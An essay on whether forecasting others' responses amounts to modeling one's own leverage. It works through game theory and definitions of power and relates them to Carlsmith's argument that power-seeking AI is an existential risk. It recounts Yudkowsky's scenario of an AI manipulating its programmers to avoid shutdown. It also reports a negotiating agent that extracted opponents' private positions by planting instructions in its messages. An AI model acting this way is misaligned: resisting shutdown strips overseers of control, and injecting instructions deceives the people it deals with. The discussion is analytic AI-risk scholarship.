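# Does predicting how others will respond require modeling one's own leverage over them?

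## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Anyone who negotiates, sells or campaigns has to anticipate how other people will react, and so does software that does these jobs. One argument in the debate about the risks of advanced AI starts from this fact. According to this argument, an agent that can predict how each of its possible moves would change other people's behavior already has a model of its own leverage over them, and leverage is a form of power. If that is right, nobody can build an AI system that deals well with people but has no grasp of power. The argument's terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

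Supply contracts are a simple case. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how Walmart lets software settle replenishment terms, without human approval, with suppliers of frequently bought, low-margin goods. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement, though the software got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), both companies and the telecom operator Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale by July 2026, and the contracts were binding.

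### One offer, worked through

Suppose a retailer uses a software agent to buy bottled water from one supplier. A case is worth $5.00 to the retailer. The agent can make a single offer of $3.20, $3.60 or $4.00 a case, and the supplier then accepts or refuses. If the supplier refuses, the retailer gains nothing.

The agent and the supplier are the players. The three offers are the agent's moves, and accepting and refusing are the supplier's. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. The retailer's payoff here is $5.00 minus the price if the deal goes through and zero if it does not. A belief is what a player expects the others to do, with probabilities where the player is unsure. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given those beliefs. If the agent is certain that the supplier will take $3.60 or more and turn down anything less, its best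 response is to offer $3.60. That earns $1.40 a case, while $4.00 earns $1.00 and $3.20 earns nothing.

Usually the agent will be unsure, and then it has to weigh each gain by the chance of getting it:

| Offer per case | Gain if the supplier accepts | Believed chance of acceptance | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | $1.80 | 20% | $0.36 |
| $3.60 | $1.40 | 70% | $0.98 |
| $4.00 | $1.00 | 90% | $0.90 |

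The best response is still $3.60, but only by a small margin. If the agent thought the chance of acceptance at that price was 60%, the expected payoff would fall to $0.84, and $4.00 would become the better offer.

The third column contains a separate forecast for each offer the agent might make. Such a rule, which gives what another actor will do for each of one's own moves, is called a response function. The agent made these forecasts to choose a price, but subtracting one from another also gives the size of the agent's effect on the supplier. Raising the offer from $3.20 to $3.60 increases the chance of a deal by 50 percentage points, and raising it another 40 cents increases it by only 20. The argument about leverage is based on this subtraction.

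Real negotiators have many more moves than three prices, including their tone, which others react to. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, PYMNTS reports, and other agents routinely walked away from one whose instructions told it that only winning mattered. One successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions by inserting instructions to them in its messages. In the water example, this would replace the guesses in the third column with something close to knowledge.

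### Why the question arises in debates about AI risk

The worry about a program that models its leverage over others, even one that only haggles with a water supplier, comes from a more general argument about power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set it out in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment, such as money, computing power and freedom from being stopped. Because power is useful for so many ends, a capable planner with almost any goal may have a reason to acquire and keep it. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. If people lose control of such a planner and its goals are bad, they face an opponent, whereas a failed bridge or a leaking reactor would leave them only with damage.

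A reason to seek power can only move a system that is able to recognize it. Carlsmith therefore confines his argument to systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
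- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are good enough to show, fairly accurately, what would come of "gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over people and the world around it.

Under Carlsmith's definition, a system with strategic awareness must have models with the right content and use them to make its plans. A program that could write a good essay about power but never used that knowledge to choose its actions would not qualify. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular algorithm or form of representation, as long as the system comes close enough to planning with such a model that the difference doesn't affect predictions of its behavior. He also says that strategic awareness comes in degrees. His rough standard is that the system could answer questions about as well as a person could, for instance on the effects of getting more computing power.

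Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. They are that (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties; (2) people will have powerful reasons to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be far more difficult to create than ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some of those deployed will seek power with very damaging effects; (5) the damage will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

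Strategic awareness matters a lot to the second premise, which concerns whether people would want such systems. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect them: strategically aware planners are useful; they may be the cheapest thing to build with the available techniques, even for jobs that do not need them; and the awareness may appear as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. He places most weight on usefulness. He writes that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if systems without the three properties could do some of the valuable work just as well.

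Negotiating, selling and campaigning make up a large part of that valuable work. If doing them well involves strategic awareness, a company that orders a first-rate AI negotiator also gets one of the three dangerous properties, whether or not it wants it. If it doesn't, the company might be able to have the negotiator without the awareness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already connected modeling other people with thinking about how to influence them. In *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, he considers an AI system that realizes its programmers might shut it down. Once the system can also model them as simplified agents with beliefs and goals, it might by default begin to look for ways to make them decide against a shutdown, or to keep them from forming beliefs that would lead to one. Yudkowsky's concept of strategic awareness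 is closely related to Carlsmith's. A negotiator, with much less at stake, also moves from "these people have beliefs and goals" to "I can affect what they decide."

### Two remarks about predicting people

Carlsmith's report contains remarks that point in opposite directions on whether dealing with people takes strategic awareness. In listing reasons why an automated economy might not need many of the systems he fears, he says that translating languages, classifying proteins and "predicting human responses" do not seem to require agentic planning and strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance". He was referring to performance in 2021, and his example of a language model was GPT-3. In a footnote, he leaves open which methods would emerge if developers pushed performance on these tasks to the limit.

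He then argues for the other side. Strategic awareness, he writes, seems closely related to the basic ability to understand what is going on, interact with other agents, including humans, and recognize available routes to one's objectives. People who want AI systems to help them in business, war or politics will therefore have reason to build ones that can find and use "available levers of real-world power". An AI negotiator belongs on the first list because it predicts human responses, but it also seems to belong on the second because it interacts with other agents and looks for routes to its objectives.

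The two remarks can both be true, since predicting and interacting are different tasks. Consider a program that estimates the supplier's chance of accepting $3.60 and passes the figure to a purchasing manager, who plans the offers. The program has no strategic awareness on Carlsmith's definition, however good its estimates are, because it does not use its model of the supplier to make plans of its own.

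This way out is limited, because Carlsmith also allows that several simple systems can combine into a strategically aware one. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One program generates plans, a second predicts how each plan would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. No single program has the goal of raising the company's earnings within the law, but the combination shows both agentic planning and strategic awareness with respect to that goal. Similarly, someone could connect the program that predicts the supplier's answers to another that picks the best offer. We would then have to ask again how much the predictions must contain about power for the pair to bargain well.

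Carlsmith advises caution about any claim that a task obviously requires some capability. In his view, arguments of the form "humans do this task with that ability, so AI systems will need the ability too" have a poor record. For example, squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and a naive argument about the usefulness of planning and broad understanding might lead someone to credit them with a lot of both. The claim that good negotiating requires a model of power is of the same kind.

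By 2025 his expectations were firmer, at least for very capable systems. In an essay that year on the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, Carlsmith treated strategic awareness as part of a broader requirement that the AI's search over plans include options for seeking power in ways nobody intended. A system can have this awareness and still never consider such an option, much as an employee may never think of embezzling. But the ability to understand the paths to power and its benefits seemed to him "the default for effective, smarter-than-human agentic planners". He thought existing AI agents already planned and pursued outcomes, at least in weak forms, but found it harder to judge whether they considered such options. He still expected people could get a great deal of useful work from systems without strategic awareness.

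### The argument in five steps

Carlsmith gives general reasons for linking strategic awareness to dealing with others. The argument from prediction is more ambitious, since it tries to derive the awareness from what a competent negotiator must be able to do anyway:

1. To do well among actors who react, an agent has to predict what they will do under each of its own possible moves.
2. Such predictions state how much the agent's moves change the others' behavior.
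3. That change is leverage, and leverage is a form of power.
4. So a competent agent represents its own leverage.
5. So a competent agent has strategic awareness.

In the water example, the first step is that the agent needs the whole column of acceptance chances, including those for the two offers it will not make. The second is to subtract adjacent chances, which gives 50 points for the first 40 cents and 20 for the next. The third is to call this result leverage, meaning how far an agent's available moves can shift a particular actor's behavior in the direction the agent wants. Influence is broader and covers any dependence of the other's behavior on one's own moves, welcome or not. The ruthless agent in the negotiation competition, for example, influenced its opponents when they walked away from it, but that was not the effect its designer had hoped for. The fourth step moves from the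 numbers to the agent that produced them. The fifth moves from one supplier and one product to power over people and the world at large.

These claims are of different kinds, and each can fail separately. The first is about what success requires, and it would be false if an agent could do well out of habit, say by always opening at 70% of last year's price. The second could still be true in that case, because it only concerns what predictions of others' responses contain when an agent does make them. The third depends on what power is, which political scientists and economists have written about at length. Someone could accept all three and still reject the fourth, because an agent might store the figures 20, 70 and 90 and never compare them. And an agent could know exactly what sways a water supplier without knowing what the agent itself would gain from more computing power, in which case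 only the fifth would fail.

Which step fails matters for Carlsmith's argument. If the first step fails, competent negotiators may need no model of their leverage at all, and the reassurance he described applies to this kind of work. If only the last step fails, a competent negotiator still has a working model of how to influence the people it deals with, but lacks a broader understanding of what power in general would do for it.

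## Predicting an action and predicting a response

The first step of the argument requires a separate forecast for each move the agent might make, though sometimes a simpler forecast works just as well. A buyer who has a forecast of an action, such as "The supplier will raise its prices in January," can stock up in December. A forecast of a response also includes how the supplier's action depends on the buyer's, as in "The supplier will raise its prices in January if we renew for one year, but hold them if we renew for three." With this forecast, the buyer can prevent the increase by renewing for three years.

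The kind of forecast an agent needs depends on the game, and above all on whether the other side sees the agent's move in time to respond.

### Two water companies

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who sell to the same market. Economists still use his model of a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Suppose a pallet of water costs $10 to produce and sells for $100 minus $1 for every pallet the two companies bring to market that day. If one company brings q pallets and its rival brings r, the first makes a profit of q × (90 − q − r) dollars. For any given r, the two factors add up to 90 − r, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So the company's best response is q = (90 − r)/2.

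When both companies load their trucks overnight, neither can see what the other is doing. If each expects the other to bring 30 pallets, each does best to bring (90 − 30)/2 = 30 pallets. The price is then $40 and each company earns $900. This is the only pair of outputs at which both companies guess right and neither could have done better by choosing differently. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium.

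The company needs to know only one thing about its rival to choose well, which is that the rival will bring 30 pallets. It doesn't need to ask how the rival's output would change if it brought 45 pallets, because that output would not change. Cournot wrote that one owner "can have no direct influence" on the other's output and can only choose what is best once the other has decided. The company therefore best-responds without any model of influence over its rival. It does have to know that each pallet it adds lowers the price by a dollar, or it would bring too many. That is an effect on what buyers pay, and pricing to customers raises its own questions about leverage.

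Now suppose one company ships in the morning and the other watches how much it ships before deciding. If the first company ships q pallets, the watcher's best response is (90 − q)/2, so it ships one pallet fewer for every two that its rival adds. The first company can use this response function to calculate its own earnings as q × (90 − q)/2, which are largest at 45 pallets. The watcher then ships 22.5, the price settles at $32.50, and the first company earns $1,012.50 while the watcher earns $506.25. Economists call the company that moves first a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed the case in 1934.

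All of the leader's advantage comes from the rival's reaction. If the rival had stayed at 30 pallets, a shipment of 45 would have lowered the price to $25 and earned the leader $675, less than the $900 from the overnight game. The rival's cut of 7.5 pallets raises the price by $7.50, which adds $337.50 across the leader's 45 pallets. This brings the leader's profit to $1,012.50 and makes 45 pallets its best choice.

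A manager in the overnight game might also use the formula (90 − q)/2 to work out that the rival will bring 30 pallets, reasoning that the rival will respond as well as it can too. But in that game q is the quantity the rival *expects* the manager to bring, and secretly loading a few more trucks doesn't change that expectation. Economists often call the formula a reaction function in both games. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, calls the name somewhat misleading for simultaneous games, since no player in them reacts to another.

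### How well the other side has to see

The leader earns its extra $112.50 only because the rival counts the trucks. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

The water companies show how this can happen. Suppose the rival is certain that the leader will ship 45 pallets, and knows that its own count is sometimes wrong. If it counts 40, it assumes it miscounted and still brings 22.5. The leader's output then has no effect on the rival's, so the leader does better by shipping 33.75 instead of 45. The rival can work this out, so it cannot stay certain that the leader will ship 45. The companies end up at 30 pallets each, the same as if neither could see the other's output.

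The weakness in this reasoning is its assumption that each side chooses one output with certainty. Bagwell's result depends on that assumption, according to *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997). If players may randomize, the game Bagwell analysed always has another equilibrium, close to the leader's outcome when the noise is small. Experimental evidence seems to support their view. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a similar game, each with a signal of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

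Charging the follower to observe the leader may weaken the leader's advantage more than making the observation imprecise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013), if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as when it cannot observe the leader at all. A rival who already feels sure of the leader's output has no reason to pay to observe it.

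Little of this matters when an agent sends a written offer, which the other side can read clearly and without effort. It matters more for moves that others can't see clearly or must work to discover, such as building up stock or preparing to switch suppliers. An agent may have less influence through these moves than a simple leader-and-follower calculation suggests.

### What one company expects of another

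Economists use conjectural variation to measure how the overnight company's view of its rival differs from the leader's. It is the change a firm expects in its rivals' output for each unit it adds to its own. In an example from RBB Economics, a firm expects its rival to add 60 units of output if it cuts its own by 100, so its conjectural variation is −0.6. The overnight companies each take the other's output as given, so their conjectural variation is zero.

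A water company with a conjectural variation of v believes that one more pallet of its own will lower the price by 1 + v dollars, one dollar directly and v dollars through the rival's reaction. It adds pallets until the profit on the last one, 90 − q − r, only just makes up for the lower price on all the others, q × (1 + v). If both companies reason like this, each brings 90/(3 + v) pallets:

| Each company expects its rival to | v | Pallets each | Price | Each earns |
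|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancel out any change | −1 | 45 | $10 | $0 |
| offset half of any change | −0.5 | 36 | $28 | $648 |
| do nothing | 0 | 30 | $40 | $900 |
| copy any change | +1 | 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 |

Depending on the response a company expects from its rival, expressed as a single number, the price can fall anywhere from the perfectly competitive level, where it equals cost, to the monopoly level. A value of −0.5 correctly describes a rival who watches the trucks. But a company can lose as much by imagining influence over its rival as by overlooking influence it has. In the overnight game, −0.5 is wrong, and two companies that both act on it earn $648 each instead of the $900 they could have earned.

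The last row can mislead in a different way. Suppose the two companies keep to 22.5 pallets each because both know that if either cheats, the other will go back to 30 for good. An economist who looked only at their prices and outputs would conclude that each expects the other to copy it. Yet a company that increased its shipment would meet no reaction that day and would face a rival bringing 30 from the next day on. The economist's figure fits what the companies do but is wrong about what would happen if one of them did something else. Critics of these models have long complained that the firms in them are "right for the wrong reasons". This error is what matters for the first step of the argument, because an agent choosing among moves needs accurate forecasts even for the moves it will not make.

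Between 1924 and 1949, economists argued about whether to require the firms in their models to have correct expectations about each other's reactions. According to Giocoli (2005), in *The escape from conjectural variations*, most of them refused, partly because this would have demanded too much of firms' ability to forecast. They doubted that real businesses could do what, according to the first step, every competent agent must do.

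### When the same players meet again

Many businesses deal with each other repeatedly, so even a secret move has consequences, because the other side sees the result and can respond next time. Cournot described how this can hurt producers who think only one day at a time. Suppose the water companies have an informal understanding to bring 22.5 pallets each, and one of them switches to its best response, 33.75. It earns $1,139.06 that day. The rival then adjusts to 28.125 pallets, and the first company's earnings drop to $949.22. After more adjustments, each smaller than the last, both companies bring 30 pallets and earn $900 a day. Although every adjustment was a best response to the rival's latest output, each company now earns $112.50 a day less than it did under the informal understanding.

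Researchers who study learning algorithms measure this kind of loss as regret, meaning how much more a learner would have earned with the best alternative. They have to decide what the opponent would have done in that case, and there are two ways to do it. Let u(a, b) be the learner's payoff when it makes move a and its opponent makes move b. Write aₜ and bₜ for the moves they actually made in round t, and bₜ(a) for what the opponent would have done in round t if the learner had made move a in every round from the start. Summing over all rounds,

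ordinary regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the learner's moves with alternatives while holding the opponent's moves fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that this comparison is hard to interpret when the opponent reacts, because it supposes that the learner moves differently while the opponent still responds to the learner's actual moves. The paper therefore introduces policy regret, which lets the opponent's moves change in response to the alternatives.

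The prisoner's dilemma shows how far apart the two measures can be. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Let the opponent play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and from then on copying whatever the other player did in the round before. Over 100 rounds, two simple policies compare like this:

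| Policy against tit-for-tat | Points earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The constant defector gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the remaining 99. Its ordinary regret is zero, because defecting was the best answer to every move its opponent made. The cooperator gets nearly three times as many points but has an ordinary regret of 200, because defecting against its opponent's 100 cooperations would have earned 500 points. No player could have earned that many, since the opponent would have answered the first defection with one of its own.

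An agent that forecasts actions perfectly does no better than the constant defector. Suppose it knows each of its opponent's moves in advance and plays the best response to that move. It foresees cooperation in the first round and defects, then foresees defection in every later round and defects again. All 100 forecasts are correct, and the agent finishes with 104 points. To earn 300, it would have to know that the opponent's next move depends on the agent's current move.

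Some learning algorithms have the same problem. A no-regret learner is one whose ordinary regret per round shrinks toward zero, so in the long run it does at least as well as its best single move would have done against the moves its opponent actually made. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo) points out that in the prisoner's dilemma such a learner ends up always defecting and does not learn that the opponent's cooperation is connected to its own. Against tit-for-tat, it cannot keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. Each cooperative move adds one or two points to its ordinary regret, so it can keep that regret low only by defecting in almost every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that some opponents with short memories force any learner to choose between the two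 kinds of regret.

### What a learner can guarantee

In 2012 Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent. Any learner has some chance p of opening with a particular move. Suppose its opponent takes one point from it in every later round if it opens with that move, and otherwise never takes anything. Over T rounds the learner's expected loss is p × (T − 1), while a player who had stuck to a different move from the start would have lost nothing. If there are only two moves, the learner opens with one of them at least half the time, so over 100 rounds the right opponent can cause an expected policy regret of at least 49.5 points. The learner's ordinary regret is zero throughout, because its moves after the first round don't affect its losses.

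The learner gets only one try against such an opponent. De Farias and Megiddo give a similar example and limit their guarantee to opponents they call flexible. Against a flexible opponent, a given strategy brings the same average payoff if the learner follows it for long enough, whatever happened before. A supplier who drops a buyer for good after one insulting offer is not flexible. The buyer has to know beforehand how people take insults, because finding out by making the offer would end the relationship.

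Things are much better if the opponent forgets. Suppose the opponent's behavior depends only on the learner's last m moves, besides the current one. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each move it chooses for a whole batch of rounds. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the repeated move, so the payoffs are those the learner would get if it had always played that way. The algorithm then learns from the average payoff of the batch. Longer batches spoil fewer rounds but leave fewer chances to learn, and the best compromise is a batch length that grows as the cube root of T. For a learner that chooses among k moves and sees only its own payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is then at most

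(m + 1) × (7k log k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

plus terms that grow more slowly. Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks toward zero. It takes its time, though. With two moves and an opponent like tit-for-tat, the formula gives about 92 after 100 rounds, when the worst possible total is 100. After a million rounds it gives about 4% of the worst possible total. These are worst-case figures, and an agent that already knows something about its opponent can do far better.

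*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extended the guarantees to games in which both players' actions change a state that each player sees only in part. Its examples include a self-driving car among human drivers and a trading program in a market where others adapt to it. The learner keeps every model that fits its data reasonably well, picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the most favorable of them, and follows that policy for a while. It ignores the results from the first few episodes, while the opponent is still adjusting to the new policy, and chooses again early if the data contradict its model.

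With this method, policy regret grows only as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors, and Arora proved that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in general. After a million episodes, the square root is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. The result assumes that the opponent reacts by a fixed rule, has a memory that is limited or fades steadily, and does not change its behavior abruptly when the learner's policy changes slightly. It also assumes that the learner can infer enough about the hidden state from a short run of observations. The guarantee covers only how much experience the learner needs. Computing the best policy in such games can be impractical even for someone who knows all the rules.

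Arora's learner separately estimates how the world works and how the opponent responds to each policy, so it contains an explicit response function, as one would expect from the first step. The 2012 batch method has no such function. It records the payoff of each move when repeated, which already includes the effect of the opponent's reaction. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm works on the same principle, following one strategy at a time for longer and longer stretches and recording its average payoff. It can bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without predicting any of its opponent's moves.

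### Where the first step holds

The first step holds for games in which the others can observe the agent's action, or at least its results, while they still have time to react, and in which their reaction is large enough to change which move is best. An offer to a water supplier easily meets these conditions, because the supplier reads the price before answering. In a one-off sealed tender, the rival bidders commit themselves before anyone opens an envelope, so a good forecast of their bids is all the agent needs to know about them. The agent still needs a response function for the buyer, who reacts after opening the envelopes.

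The reaction can also be too small to matter. A wheat farmer who brings one more truckload to market doesn't change any other farmer's plans, and many individuals in large populations have similarly little influence. Arora and colleagues found something similar in repeated games in 2018. If both players use no-regret algorithms that a few recent moves barely affect, low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. Their measure of policy regret includes only the opponent's reaction to a limited number of recent moves, and such an opponent barely reacts over that short a period. Over a longer period, a patient player can still change the opponent's behavior substantially, and a learner that ignores its own influence can be exploited.

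Even where the conditions hold, the step is worded a little too strongly. An agent in these games has to take the others' reactions into account when choosing its moves. Predicting those reactions is the obvious way, and against an opponent who gives no second chance it may be the only one. But if the agent can try each policy for long enough and the others forget, it can choose using a record of what each policy earned.

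## When a predicted response is a measure of power

The second step of the argument is to subtract one forecast of the water supplier's answer from another, and the third is to call the difference a form of power. One of the best-known definitions of power in political science supports the third step. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do".

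Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right side of the road. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn left at an intersection where most of them normally go straight.

### Power as a subtraction

Dahl expressed the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

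M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not. M stands for *Macht*, German for "power". Suppose the chance that the Senate will vote for higher taxes is 0.4 if the president appeals for them on national television and 0.1 otherwise. The president's power over the vote through the appeal is then 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3.

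Dahl's other example is a student named Jones, whose chance of reading a certain book over the holidays is about 0.01. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 0.01, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

Both p₁ and p₂ are forecasts of what B will do, one for each of two moves A could make. An agent that can predict the responses to two of its own moves can therefore calculate M, its power on this definition, with a single subtraction. The water agent has forecasts for three offers and also knows that it will get no water if it makes no offer, so it has four moves and can calculate M for six pairs of them.

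With so many possible offers, M depends on which alternative an offer is compared with. The $3.60 offer has an M of 0.7 compared with making no offer, 0.5 compared with offering $3.20, and −0.2 compared with offering $4.00. Dahl's examples avoid this problem because A either acts or doesn't, but an agent choosing among many prices has to decide what it would otherwise have done.

Dahl added that A must act before B responds and that there must be some connection between them. The water companies that load their trucks overnight fail both conditions, since neither can see what the other is doing, and M between them is zero. Timing can also show who really has power. In one of Dahl's examples, a company president announces new policies and the top officials always comply, but every policy turns out to have come from the head of sales.

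M can also be negative. Dahl describes a father whose son would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father clearly has influence over his son, but it works against him. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that if such a father knows about the spite, he can still get his way by ordering the opposite of what he wants. In this case the prediction does more than measure the father's leverage, because without it he would influence his son but not get what he wants.

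### Forecasts that contain no power

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954. They had hardly any records of what the senators had done before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that this method could give badly wrong results. Suppose a senator always guesses correctly how the majority will vote and then votes the same way. Every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails, so he gets the highest possible score, even though the Senate has power over him and not the other way around. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

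The chameleon is also an excellent forecaster. "If I vote yes, the bill will pass" is true every time he votes yes, but he can't learn from it what would happen if he changed his vote.

A software agent that learns from old deals can make the opposite mistake and overlook leverage that it has. Suppose the water supplier has spare stock in some weeks and is busy in others, and that its chances of accepting are as follows:

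| | Accepts $3.20 | Accepts $3.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with spare stock | 60% | 95% |
| Busy weeks | 10% | 60% |

If the retailer's staff always offered $3.20 when the supplier had spare stock and $3.60 when it was busy, their records show 60% acceptance at both prices. An agent that trusts these records will conclude that the extra 40 cents has no effect and will always offer $3.20. Its expected payoff is then $1.08 a case in weeks with spare stock and $0.18 in busy weeks. Offering $3.60 would have raised these to $1.33 and $0.84.

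The second step of the argument therefore applies only to forecasts of what would happen if the agent made one move or another in the same circumstances, whatever it usually does in them. Dahl avoided the word "cause" to stay out of the philosophical disputes about it, but M measures power only if A's action causes the difference. This requirement only slightly weakens the argument, because an agent that has to choose between offers needs such forecasts anyway, as the lost profits show.

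### What power costs and how firmly it holds

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued that M is inadequate because it omits what it costs A to acquire or use the power and what it would cost B to refuse. He called B's cost of refusing the strength of A's power.

Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, describe the model behind this. A promises B a reward worth r for doing something and threatens a penalty worth t for not doing it. If doing it costs B an amount x, B gets r − x by complying and −t by refusing. B therefore complies if

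r + t > x

Suppose reading the book would reduce Jones's holiday enjoyment by 10 units. A threat to take away 12 units is enough to make him read it, and so is a threat to take away 100. M is the same for both. But if a friend invites Jones to go skiing, and reading would now reduce his enjoyment by 20 units, he will defy the weaker threat and still obey the stronger one. Predicting his response under his current plans doesn't show this difference. The agent would also need to know how Jones would respond if his plans changed, or what he stands to lose.

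The agent's own costs are less of a problem, because to find its best response it has to compare them with what its influence achieves. The water agent stops at $3.60 because a better chance of a deal isn't worth another 40 cents a case.

Dahl welcomed Harsanyi's addition. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl made a point of drawing attention to it in *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of New Haven politics, and praised it again in later works. The subtraction is still part of the measure, but M alone doesn't show how much pressure it would take to undo the effect.

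### Definitions that disagree

Riker compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four different meanings. In one of his examples, three people have equal chances to influence an outcome but no chance to influence one another. The definitions give these results:

| Definition | What counts as power | Power of each person |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/3 |
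| March | The ability to narrow the range of outcomes | Equal to the others' |
| Dahl | A change in the probability of another's action | 0 |
| Cartwright | The strongest net pressure one can put on another | 0 |
| Karlsson | How far one can raise or lower another's reward | 0 |

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik imagined voters joining a coalition one at a time, and measured each voter's power as the share of possible orders in which that voter turns the coalition into a majority. With three equal voters, the second to join always does this. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a power of one third. If the voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, their power is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The voter with 49 votes has no more power than the voter with one, because each can form a majority with the largest voter but not without it.

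Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of what a cause is. In the first, a cause is like a recipe, such as heating iron to make it glow. In the second, a cause is the complete set of conditions necessary and sufficient for the outcome. Dahl's definition of power mostly fits the first idea, while Shapley and Shubik's is closer to the second. Riker preferred the second and suggested revising the usual definition of power to fit it.

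An agent choosing a move needs recipes, and a response function is a collection of them, so Dahl's definition suits the argument about leverage better. But an agent can have power over an outcome without having any over the other people involved. In the overnight game, a water company can't change its rival's output, yet each extra pallet it brings lowers the market price by a dollar. Similarly, a committee member who expects the other two to vote on opposite sides can tell from that forecast alone that her vote will decide the matter. Agents can therefore learn about some of their power even in games where the first step of the argument fails.

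It is also possible to have power over someone's welfare without having power over what they do. A retailer can hurt a small supplier by paying its bills late. If the supplier needs the business so badly that it will deliver the next order whether or not the retailer pays on time, M for that delivery is zero. The retailer has considerable power over the supplier on Georg Karlsson's definition, but none of it appears in a forecast of deliveries.

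### Power without a move

Suppose a regulator drops a plan to limit how much groundwater companies may pump, because it expects that a large bottling company would leave the region in response. The company has made no threat and may not even have heard of the plan. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this "the rule of anticipated reactions". Such cases are a serious problem for a definition of power that compares what happens when someone acts with what happens when they don't.

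Nagel (1968) objected in *Some questions about the concept of power* that Dahl's conditions exclude this kind of influence because they require the power holder to take a positive action. Suppose the regulator is 90% likely to drop the plan whether or not the company threatens to leave, which makes M zero. If the regulator believed that the company didn't mind the limit, it might be only 20% likely to drop the plan, so the company's wishes raise the probability by 70 percentage points even without a threat.

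Dahl changed his definition to deal with this. According to Baldwin, the 1976 edition of Dahl's textbook *Modern Political Analysis* defined influence by how A's preferences, rather than A's actions, change B's behavior. Dahl was responding to a book that his former student Nagel had published the year before.

An agent working for the bottling company could easily miss the company's power over the regulator. It might predict that a threat would have no effect and conclude that the company has no leverage. It would notice its mistake if it also considered moves that would give up that power. For instance, if the company signed a thirty-year lease on its plant, the regulator would stop expecting it to leave, and the chance that the regulator would drop the plan might fall to 20%. A response function can therefore include power that works through anticipated reactions if it covers enough moves.

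Samuel and Zelditch argue that power becomes less visible as people learn what to expect from each other. If B already knows what A wants and what refusing would cost, A doesn't need to make a demand. A also tends not to make demands it can't enforce. So two parties who know each other well may make hardly any threats or promises for an agent to learn from, even if one of them nearly always gets its way.

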